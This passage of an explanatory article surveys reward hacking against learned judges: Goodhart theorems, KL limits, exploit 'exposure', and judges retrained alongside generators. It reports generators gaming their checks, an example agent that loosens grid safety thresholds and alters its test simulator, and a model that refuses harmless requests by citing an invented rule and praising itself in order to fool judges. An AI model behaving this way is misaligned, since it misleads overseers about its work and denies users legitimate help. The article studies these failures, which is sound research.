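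In the general proof, each possible generator is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of its outputs. The average score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, so generators with the same average score lie on a flat surface, and the surfaces for different scores are parallel. True quality has its own set of parallel surfaces. Unless the two sets coincide, they cross, and from any crossing point some direction raises the score and lowers quality. Looking only at generators that already score well doesn't help, because the surfaces cross there too.

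There are exceptions when the choices are limited. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any of three rooms, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy score while lowering the true count. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. For any finite list of behaviours that aren't all alike, some useful unhackable proxy exists. A language model falls between a finite list and the theorem's setting. It has infinitely many possible settings, but the theorem applies only if the probability of every possible text can be adjusted independently, and even billions of parameters don't allow that.

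The theorem is about what could happen, including possibilities that hardly matter. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some behaviour would wash no dishes but solve climate change. That behaviour has a low proxy score and high true value, but training would never find it. So the theorem doesn't show that a given judge will fail. It rules out a proof that a judge that differs from true quality is safe under any amount of optimisation. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to restrict what the generator can do, control how hard it optimises, or use methods that don't optimise a reward.

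### When a KL limit fails

People usually control optimisation by limiting KL divergence, as Stiennon and colleagues did with a penalty. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty worked much like stopping early. At a given KL divergence, a generator trained with the penalty scored higher with the small judge than one trained without it, but its gold score was no higher. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

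A limit on KL divergence bounds the average change in the generator's probabilities. Whether this protects quality depends on how quickly the judge's errors become rarer as they get larger. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of incomes or financial returns, they become rarer more slowly than any exponential.

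*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that heavy-tailed errors can make a KL limit ineffective. No matter how small the limit or how high the target score, some generator stays within the limit and reaches the target with almost no improvement in quality.

Suppose the share of outputs that the judge overrates by more than x points is 1/x³, so that it overrates one output in a billion by more than 1,000 points. If training raises the frequency of those outputs to 1% and leaves the others in their old proportions, the average score rises by about 10 points or more, because 1% of the outputs are now overrated by more than 1,000 points each. The KL divergence is only about 0.15. If training instead makes errors of more than a million points occur once in 100,000 outputs, the average score still rises by at least 10 points, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003.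 Nearly all the outputs, and their quality, are the same as before. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 10 points would require a KL divergence of 50.

This failure makes optimisation useless but not necessarily harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak version of Goodhart's law. In the strong version, over-optimising the measure damages the true goal. They proved that which version applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

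Kwa and colleagues showed that a bad generator exists within the limit, but not that training would find it. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open-source judges, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, but the larger judge's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that the larger judge would overrate. The highest-scoring string they found was only about 2 points above average, and it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 while raising the average score by only 0.02 points. These judges therefore seem safe from this failure, though no search could cover more than a tiny part of the possible texts.

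Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty lets quality rise without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound. They doubt that errors are independent in practice, and without independence, light tails don't guarantee this result. For instance, a judge may be exactly right about very good and very bad outputs but noisy about mediocre ones. This judge is unbiased at every level of quality, but under strong selection nearly all the chosen outputs are mediocre ones that scored too high by chance, because those are far more common than outputs good enough to deserve the same score.

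Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence also explains the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, in which quality fell even though judges seem to have light tails. In the worked example, the output that the judge overrates most is also one of the worst, which is a simple case of this dependence.

A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the score, so that no single output receives an enormous reward. This does little harm if the huge scores are all errors. For a stock-trading system, though, they may be real, because a few very large gains and losses can account for much of the true result. A capped score would teach the system to ignore those gains and losses.

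### When an agent chooses among outcomes

A flawed summary does limited harm, but a system that acts in the world can bring about many more outcomes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a developer would have to specify to make such a system safe. In their model, the developer fixes a proxy in advance, which may be a formula or a learned judge. A very capable agent then works out how its environment behaves and brings about the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score.

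They compare this agent with one that acts at random. In this model, harm comes from pursuing the wrong target competently. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary score might rearrange the world into something nobody would want.

Marklund and colleagues then prove a lower bound on how many bits of information the proxy must contain about what people want. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the developer must identify. The developer must identify many because they don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to reach each one, the proxy must in effect include about a million. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues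 suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the developer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

In one example, an agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is scored by a proxy that counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A developer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but there are too many possible tricks to forbid them all in advance.

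The bound depends on strong assumptions. The main theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of every other, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. But learned judges are useful because they generalise from one case to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues add a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement stays about as large. Their argument assumes that if an agent can't reach one outcome in a group, it can't reach any of the others. That seems too pessimistic for a broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody has tampered with the safety systems", which a capable agent could probably reach in many ways.

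The size of the bound also varies enormously with the inputs. In the simplest version of the model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the developer wants a safe one at least half the time. If one outcome in a hundred is safe and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 300 megabytes. That would take a lot of human labelling, but it is not an impossible amount of data. The requirement becomes hopeless only if safe outcomes are vanishingly rare among those the agent could reach, and a sceptic would mainly dispute that they are.

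Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, however little information a proxy may contain, some proxy of that size does better than acting at random when it is optimised by some limited amount. Best-of-n selection with a small n, early stopping and a KL penalty all limit optimisation, as do quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options instead of taking the best. Developers can't use the theorem to work out where to set the limit. In the worked example the best limit was near n = 40, but finding it required knowing the true quality of the outputs, which the judge was supposed to estimate.

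## Which flaws in a judge a trained model finds

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test set, meaning how often its verdicts match labels held back from training. But they need a judge that is reliable under training, meaning its score keeps tracking quality while a generator learns to raise that score. A judge can be accurate on the test set and still unreliable under training, like the one with the rare flaw in the worked example, because the test outputs weren't produced to score well. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of judges for robots, warns that agreement rates measured in the usual way overstate a judge's value for training, and that robotics still has no shared benchmark for how easily a generator can exploit a judge.

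A judge's accuracy does help when the difference between judges is large. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer medical and science questions. A judge went through a checklist for each question and credited the answer for every item it judged satisfied. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited items that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The researchers ran each setting only once, though the medical result for GPT-4o-mini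 recurred when they trained two larger models.

When judges are closer in accuracy, the test result says much less about what training will do.

### When the gold judge is deceived too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a gold judge in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of its scores.

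Some of these judges gave a score directly and had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. Others wrote out their reasoning first and had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion. The reasoning judges learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning and scores, and reinforcement learning then rewarded them for giving scores close to the gold judge's. The researchers then trained three generators, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps.

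Most generators trained against the direct judges reached their judge's maximum score of 9, while their gold scores followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but even the largest didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

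With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, by contrast, gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, and stayed high. The table lists these outcomes alongside each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Small judge | Test agreement | Gold scores of its generators |
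|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, direct | 87.82 | Fell as training went on |
| 14 billion, direct, given criteria written by the gold judge | 89.72 | Fell as training went on |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.34 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without copying | 85.99 | Fell as training went on |

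Test agreement predicted these outcomes poorly. The judge with the highest agreement led to exploitation. Agreement differed by only 0.05 points between the 4-billion-parameter judge that had copied the gold judge's reasoning and the 8-billion-parameter judge that hadn't, yet their generators' gold scores moved in opposite directions.

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found a problem with the reasoning judges, which look like a solution on the graphs. One generator, built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, learned to refuse harmless requests, cite a made-up rule as the reason, and praise its own answer. All 100 outputs that the researchers inspected did this. In the example they print, the gold judge's reasoning treats the invented rule as real and gives the top score, even though its instructions already told it to check for outputs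 designed to win high scores and to treat them as very poor. The researchers tried several stricter versions of the instructions, without success.

The same generator did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with a baseline model's. It won 89.6% of the comparisons in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. It won only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder general questions, and generators built on the other two models didn't do as well. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, a new generator won 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard questions, again with outputs that misled GPT-4.1.

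The gold judge used by Gao and colleagues may have shared blind spots with their small judges. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the same outputs did fool both the gold judge and the small judges, so the gold scores recorded exploitation as improvement. One likely reason is that the small judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. When a small judge had not learned this, the generators fooled only the small judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning makes a small judge more effective, which is true if the gold judge's scores are the standard. But imitation may equally have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses. That can't be the whole explanation, since the outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. However, GPT-4.1 is another OpenAI model and may share some weaknesses with gpt-oss-120b.

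*No Free Checker* suggests scoring outputs again with a panel of judges that the generator never trained against. Mahmoud and colleagues did roughly this with three models from different companies. Such a panel should catch flaws that are peculiar to one judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues accept that it might still share failures with the judges it was checking. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reading the outputs exposed what two automated judges had missed.

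### A flaw has to be written before it can be rewarded

An earlier paper, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), studied judges that decide whether an answer to a mathematics problem matches the known correct one. The researchers fine-tuned a small judge, which raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62% on a set of difficult cases and made its acceptances more reliable. They then trained a generator against it. After about 450 iterations the reward rose sharply, while correctness, as estimated by GPT-4o, then fell steeply. The generator was submitting single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text. The original judge, before fine-tuning, also accepted many such outputs when the researchers tested it directly, yet a different generator trained against that judge never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suspected that their generators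 weren't strong enough to exploit it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more specific explanation. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the generator writes it and the judge accepts it. They therefore define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = N × p × a,

where N is the number of outputs in each training step, p is the share of the starting generator's outputs that show the pattern, and a is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. The result is the number of times per step that the generator should expect a reward for the pattern when training begins. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the generator would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

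They tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and 14 known patterns, including stray symbols, gibberish and unsupported claims to be correct. On its own, the generator produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 outputs. With N at 256, the combined exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every pattern. They therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the generator on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with examples of the patterns.

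The researchers randomly divided the patterns into three groups and rotated their frequencies across three versions of the generator, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. The judge's tendency to accept each pattern stayed the same, so if the generator's first exploit changed between versions, the frequency of the patterns was the likely reason.

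The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each. Twenty-four combined four judges, three versions of the generator, and a hard and an easy set of problems. Nine more tested three further judges on the hard problems, and the last three used a generator without planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that used it and that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations.

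Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in each the generator first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest judge error rate (a in the formula) was exploited first in only 6 of these runs, and the pattern with the highest generator frequency (p) in only 2. In 5 runs, the first pattern exploited ranked highest on neither measure, only on their product. The error rate was much better at the easier task of predicting which patterns the generator would exploit at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, an exploited pattern ranked above an unexploited one with probability 0.94 by error rate and 0.97 by exposure.

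In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that the one with the higher exposure was either written less often by the starting generator or accepted less often by the judge. In one run, the starting generator wrote the first pattern in 2.13% of its outputs and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems, so its exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.3. The judge accepted the second pattern on 90% of problems, but it appeared in only 0.59% of outputs, so its exposure was 1.4. The generator began exploiting the first pattern at step 60. In all six runs, the generator exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, and exploitation began within a range of steps that the researchers had written down beforehand.

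Exposure predicts only which exploit the generator finds first. In three of these six runs, the second pattern later displaced the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more readily. Once most of the generator's outputs use one exploit, another can spread only if it earns rewards more often, so the judge's error rate matters more as training continues.

Blocking a known pattern also did little to prevent exploitation. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the generator had exploited first. The generator exploited a different pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

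### Why exploitation began on hard problems

All 12 runs with exploitation used the hard problems, which the original generator had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It had solved the easy problems five to seven times in eight. On the easy problems, even patterns with an exposure above 9 did not spread.

The reason lies in how the training algorithm, known as GRPO, turns rewards into updates. The generator answers each problem eight times, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average for those eight answers, much as in the earlier example with four summaries. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers and each accepted answer earns 1 point, the advantage of an accepted answer is

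√[7(1 − q) / (8q)].

An exploit's advantage is about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight answers that the judge accepts, and about 0.54 if it is one of six accepted. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted roughly a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted exploit received an advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems.

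An exploit must also do better than the generator's ordinary attempts to solve the problem. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern 61% of the time. The pattern does better than ordinary attempts on hard problems, where they pass about 21% of the time, but slightly worse on average on easy problems, where they pass about 64% of the time.

The two sets of problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. But the calculation suggests a dilemma for developers, because exploits gain the most on the same problems where the generator has the most to learn.

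### Why a more accurate judge did worse

Lyu and colleagues included both judges behind the earlier puzzle. The fine-tuned judge was right on 97.9% of the generator's ordinary answers, and the original on 93.3%. But on hard problems, the generator exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three versions and the original in only one.

The accuracy test used 1,000 of the generator's ordinary answers, half of them correct, so it barely covered the planted patterns. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of these patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at assessing ordinary answers but worse at assessing a few strange ones. Because the starting generators were the same for both judges, the difference in exposure came entirely from the judges. The original judge's highest exposure reached the level at which exploitation occurred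 in only one version. This fits what Huang and colleagues observed, though their generator had no planted patterns and nobody has measured the exposures in their runs.

Another judge, xVerify, had an accuracy of 98.5%, only 0.6 points above the fine-tuned judge's. It accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and the generator never exploited it. A larger version of xVerify also resisted exploitation when Huang and colleagues trained a generator against it.

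xVerify gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. Huang and colleagues think this helps, because an output can't steer reasoning that the judge never writes. Yet the direct judges trained by Liu and colleagues also wrote no reasoning, and generators exploited all of them. The difference may lie in the task. xVerify compares a short answer with a known correct one, whereas the judges in the other experiment had to decide how good an open-ended answer was.

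An accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error. A judge that rejects correct answers leaves some of the generator's successes unrewarded, but one that accepts wrong answers gives the generator mistakes to exploit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter generator against deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact verifier scored every output. The kind of error predicted the outcome of a run, and verifiers that erred towards acceptance led to exploitation.

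### What an audit can miss

To measure exposure, Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 outputs for each combination of generator version and problem set, about 5% of the outputs in a single training run. A developer could use such an audit to reject a judge before training starts, but so far the evidence for it comes from only one small generator, one training algorithm and mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

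The planted patterns were also far more common than natural ones. In the main runs, the generator exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92, about 70 times the highest exposure its unplanted patterns could have reached. The three runs without planting showed no exploitation. Huang and colleagues studied a generator that found exploits without planted patterns, but it had 7 billion parameters and trained for longer. Nobody has yet shown that exposure predicts exploits that arise without planting.

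An audit also covers only the patterns someone thought to look for. The invented rules and self-praise in Liu and colleagues' experiment raised the reward only after hundreds of steps, and a sample from the untrained generator might well have contained nothing like the finished version. Training can make the parts of an exploit more common before the generator combines them, and a measurement at the start would miss this.

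### Exploitation without intent

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe exploitation by highly capable models as strategic, and argue that such models can learn to treat the judge as separate from the task. The runs by Lyu and colleagues can be explained without strategy. The researchers planted the patterns themselves and could usually predict which one the generator would adopt from two frequencies, neither of which depends on the generator's knowledge or aims. If a stray symbol earns an above-average reward, the generator learns to write more stray symbols.

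The refusals that deceived the gold judge look far more calculated, but they could have developed in the same way. An answer with a little self-praise scores slightly higher and becomes more common, then some of its variants add a made-up rule and score higher still. The same process could have produced the arguments that misled human evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues. This doesn't rule out deliberate exploitation by a model that understands how people are judging it.

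Outputs don't always get worse, even when the generator writes an exploit and the judge rewards it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tested three settings, and in each the generator was already producing wrong outputs that the verifier accepted at the start. Correctness fell from the beginning in one setting and only later in another. In the third, it rose throughout the recorded period because correct answers were also spreading.

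## Retraining the judge as the generator improves

In the experiments so far, the judge usually stayed fixed while the generator changed, so a trick that earned a reward at step 100 still earned one at step 1,000. Lyu and colleagues blocked two of these tricks by hand, and the generator found different ones almost immediately. The main response to exploitation is to automate this blocking. Developers keep training the judge throughout the run and add the generator's latest outputs to its training data as negative examples, so that a trick stops earning rewards once the generator uses it often.

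Repeated retraining suits discriminators because the software can automatically label which outputs the generator wrote. Retraining a preference model, by contrast, requires new choices from people, as in the backflip experiment.

### One cycle

Suppose a discriminator scores summaries of news articles and overrates any summary that ends "The council confirmed this." Hardly any of the editor's summaries end that way, and neither do the generator's at first, so the judge has had almost no training on the phrase. A cycle then runs as follows:

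1. The generator writes 1,000 summaries. One happens to end with the phrase and scores 0.9, while the others score about 0.5.
2. Reinforcement learning makes the phrase more probable. After some rounds, 300 of every 1,000 summaries end with it.
3. The software labels the latest 1,000 summaries as generated, adds 1,000 of the editor's as references, and trains the judge on the mixture.
4. The phrase now appears in 300 generated summaries and, say, one reference. The ideal score for a summary with the phrase is therefore 1/301, or about 0.003. For a summary without it, the ideal score is 999/1,699, or 0.59.
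5. The generator trains against the updated judge, and the phrase becomes rare again.

Nobody has to notice the phrase or write a rule against it. Real systems often update the judge at nearly every step, which can stop a trick much earlier than this.

According to the Stanford slides, step 3 labels even the generator's good outputs as negatives, but the judge will still give successful outputs at least 0.5 as long as each training batch has equal numbers of positives and negatives. Let s be the share of the negatives that are successes. All the positives are successes, so the ideal score for a success is 1/(1 + s). This falls from 1 if the generator never succeeds to 0.5 if it always does, while the ideal score for a failure is 0.

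The answer works only if the judge treats all successes alike. The ideal discriminator in the earlier example with three grades of summary did not, and it gave excellent summaries a score of only 0.20 against the later generator.

The slides also report that a robot learning from 50 demonstrations succeeded 26% of the time when it copied them directly and 62% of the time after reinforcement learning with a learned classifier as its reward.

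### When the cycle breaks down

According to the slides, this kind of training can be unstable, partly because the judge can become too accurate for the generator to learn from. The generator's early outputs are easy to tell apart from the examples of good output, and a judge that identifies them all gives every one a score near zero, so the scores barely show which outputs were better.

The usual remedy is to limit the judge's training. Bou and colleagues skip the judge's update whenever its recent accuracy is above a threshold, which was 75% in most of their experiments. If the generator learns a new way to fool the judge, the accuracy falls and the updates resume. The software also forces an update after many consecutive skips.

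In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) used a similar rule for a system that accompanies musicians. For the first 200 steps, they updated the judge once for every five updates of the generator. After that, they updated it only when the generator's recent outputs scored well, at roughly 0.63 or above. Over the whole run, they updated the generator 1,000 times and the judge 67 times. A judge can also be too weak at the start, so *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which combines a discriminator with a verifier, trains the judge alone for the first 20 steps.

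Old tricks can also return. Once the generator abandons a trick, its latest outputs no longer contain examples of it, and a judge trained only on those outputs may stop detecting it. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) observed a generator cycling through a fixed set of tricks in this way. To counter this, they drew half of the judge's training examples from the current batch and half from a replay buffer, a store of the generator's past outputs.

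Without the buffer, the judge's own reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Eventually the judge gave the same verdict on everything, and the generator stopped improving. It solved 35.4% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 41.3% for the full method. Removing the buffer hurt performance more than removing any one of the other four components tested.

Even with a replay buffer, the generator's scores can swing up and down. They rise when the generator finds a feature that the judge mistakes for quality, then fall as the judge adapts. To smooth these swings, Bou and colleagues kept two copies of the judge in their largest experiment. They trained one as usual and used the other to compute the rewards, moving it only 0.5% of the way towards the first at each update. At that rate it takes about 140 updates to close half of a gap between them, so the reward changes gradually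 but also responds slowly when the generator finds a new way to exploit the judge.

Cai and colleagues instead had the judge compare a generated answer with an expert's answer to the same question, without knowing which was which. The judge either picked the answer it thought was the expert's or declared a tie. In the mathematics experiments, it earned 1 point for a correct pick and 0.55 for a tie. Guessing earns 0.5 on average, so a tie is the better choice unless the judge is more than 55% sure. The generator earned 1 point for fooling the judge and 0.6 for a tie. As its answers approach the expert's, ties therefore give it a steady reward instead of one that depends on the judge's guess. Without the tie option, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6%. The method was stable on mathematics, but scores still oscillated in poetry writing.

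### Reference answers as the only reward

Bou and colleagues at Edison Scientific tested the idea by training a judge alongside the generator. Apart from a format check and a KL penalty, the generator's only reward was the judge's estimate of how likely an answer was to be a reference. They published the study as a preprint in October 2026, along with their code.

The generator and the judge are separate Qwen3 language models. For each prompt, the generator writes its reasoning and then an answer. The judge reads the prompt and the answer but not the reasoning, and replies with a single letter, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The generator's reward is the probability the judge gives to A.

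Three of the tasks have answers that a program (the verifier) can check: multiplying two four-digit numbers, writing a Python expression that combines three or four given numbers to reach a target (Countdown-Code), and working out a chemical formula from a line of text that encodes a molecule's structure. Bou and colleagues withheld the verifier from the judge-only runs and used it to measure the results. The table compares the judge-only runs with three alternatives.

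| Training method | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifier multiplied by judge | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| Judge only, same size as generator | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| Judge only, larger than generator | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |

The figures for multiplication and chemistry are accuracies. Those for Countdown-Code are average rewards, with 0.2 given for a readable but wrong answer. If all the generator's answers were readable, an average of 0.878 means it solved about 85% of the problems.

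On multiplication and Countdown-Code, the larger judge's lead over the verifier could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Bou and colleagues also trained the judge-only runs for longer and reported each run's best result on the evaluation set, which gives longer runs more opportunities to score high. These results are good evidence that a judge can match a verifier on these tasks, but weak evidence that it can beat one.

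The judge's lead on chemical formulae is too large to be due to chance. The verifier only marked answers right or wrong, so when every answer to a problem was wrong, as often happened early on, the generator learned nothing from them. The judge could score a nearly correct formula higher than one that was far off. But supervised fine-tuning beat both methods by a wide margin, so a developer with these reference answers would have done best to train the generator to copy them.

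The formula 1/(1 + s) makes the multiplication result less surprising. Each problem has one right answer, which is always the reference, so an ideal discriminator is almost a verifier. It scores a correct answer 0.91 when the generator is right 10% of the time and 0.51 when the generator is right 95% of the time, but it always scores a wrong answer 0. The training algorithm rescales the scores for each problem, so the shrinking gap between right and wrong answers does little harm. This pattern probably explains why the judge's accuracy at spotting generated answers fell towards 50% while its scores still tracked correctness. A discriminator lacks this advantage with summaries, because a good summary may look nothing like the reference.

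The judge also received more than examples. Its instructions for multiplication described the references as exact products, and its instructions for Countdown-Code listed the rules that a valid solution must follow. GPT-5.5 wrote the Countdown-Code references, and a program discarded any that failed a check. The reward did not use the verifier directly, but the verifier's standard still influenced training through the judge's instructions and the choice of references.

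### Judge size

The size of the judge made a large difference in Countdown-Code, where the generator had 1.7 billion parameters. The generator's performance levelled off or got worse with the smaller judges, and came close to the verifier's result with a 14-billion-parameter judge. It overtook the verifier only with the 32-billion-parameter judge, after about 4,000 steps. The larger judges' scores also corresponded more closely to how far wrong an answer was. Bou and colleagues call judge capacity a practical bottleneck because a large judge makes training expensive, though developers can discard it afterwards.

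The earlier results of Cai and colleagues fit this pattern. In their method, RARO, a single language model acts as both generator and judge, so the judge is never larger than the generator. RARO consistently did worse than training with a verifier. On arithmetic puzzles similar to Countdown-Code, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 54.4% with RARO and 57.7% with a verifier. On more general mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5% with RARO and 66.2% with a verifier. RARO beat the other methods that used no verifier, the best of which reached 49.3% on the same mathematics problems. The two studies used different models and problems, so judge size may not fully explain their different results.

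RARO's judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and without this reasoning it declared a tie every time. Sharing one model between the judge and the generator limits the extra compute per training step to 15% to 32% over verifier training, but RARO also needs more steps.

RARO's judge remained useful after training, unlike an ideal discriminator, whose scores all converge on 0.5. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each mathematics problem and used the judge to choose among them in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%.

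Poems have no verifier, so Cai and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare the generator's poems with published poems on the same themes. GPT-5 chose the generator's poem 25.0% of the time after RARO and 5.9% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. The improvement is large in GPT-5's comparisons, but they report no ratings by human readers.

### Keeping outputs varied

A generator can also collapse onto a few outputs that score well. A frozen judge doesn't prevent this, but a co-trained discriminator should, because it gives lower scores to outputs the generator overuses.

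*Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this reasoning. The paper concludes that there was no obvious collapse, because repetitive outputs should be easy for the judge to spot and the judge's accuracy kept dropping after each generator update. That inference is risky, because a generator that jumped from one narrow set of outputs to another would also keep lowering the judge's accuracy.

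Bou and colleagues measured variety directly. They asked a generator for a plausible research abstract without naming a field. Their 5,000 reference abstracts all came from medicine and biology. In one run, the judge was a frozen model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which compared each generated abstract with a real one and rewarded the generator for abstracts that passed as real. They told the judge that the real abstracts were biomedical. By the end, 125 of the 128 abstracts they inspected were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. The wording varied, and the two they print both received the maximum reward.

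With a co-trained judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first and then returned to about its starting level. Retraining alone may not explain the contrast between the runs, because the co-trained judge was also a different model, Qwen3-14B, which scored abstracts one at a time on a continuous scale and had trained on the references. A fairer test would be to freeze a copy of that judge partway through training and see whether the generator collapses.

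The music study by Wu and colleagues has a cleaner comparison. Their generator chooses chords for a melody as the melody plays, without knowing the next note. Frozen learned judges score how well the chords fit the melody, and written rules penalise faults such as repeating a chord more than four times in a row. Trained on these rewards alone, the generator settled into a few safe chords. Wu and colleagues then added a discriminator, trained alongside the generator, that estimates from the chords alone whether they come from a collection of composed songs.

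In the table, harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the current chord, and diversity estimates the number of distinct chord patterns in the output.

| System | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Composed songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

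The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. The gain in diversity was much larger than the variation between runs, but the gain in harmony was about the same size as that variation.

Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system. They rated it as quicker to adapt than ReaLchords, an earlier system, and felt more in control. One complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But ReaLchords was trained on fewer songs, and the musicians didn't try the new system without its discriminator, so we can't tell from their ratings how much the discriminator contributed.

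Further tests showed that the discriminator wasn't enough by itself. When Wu and colleagues doubled its weight in the reward, harmony fell to 0.456 because the generator favored realistic chords over fitting the melody. When they removed the written rules but kept the discriminator, the generator produced invalid chord sequences that exploited the remaining rewards. The total reward is a sum, so a high score for fitting the melody may have made up for a low score for realism.

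### What retraining can and cannot repair

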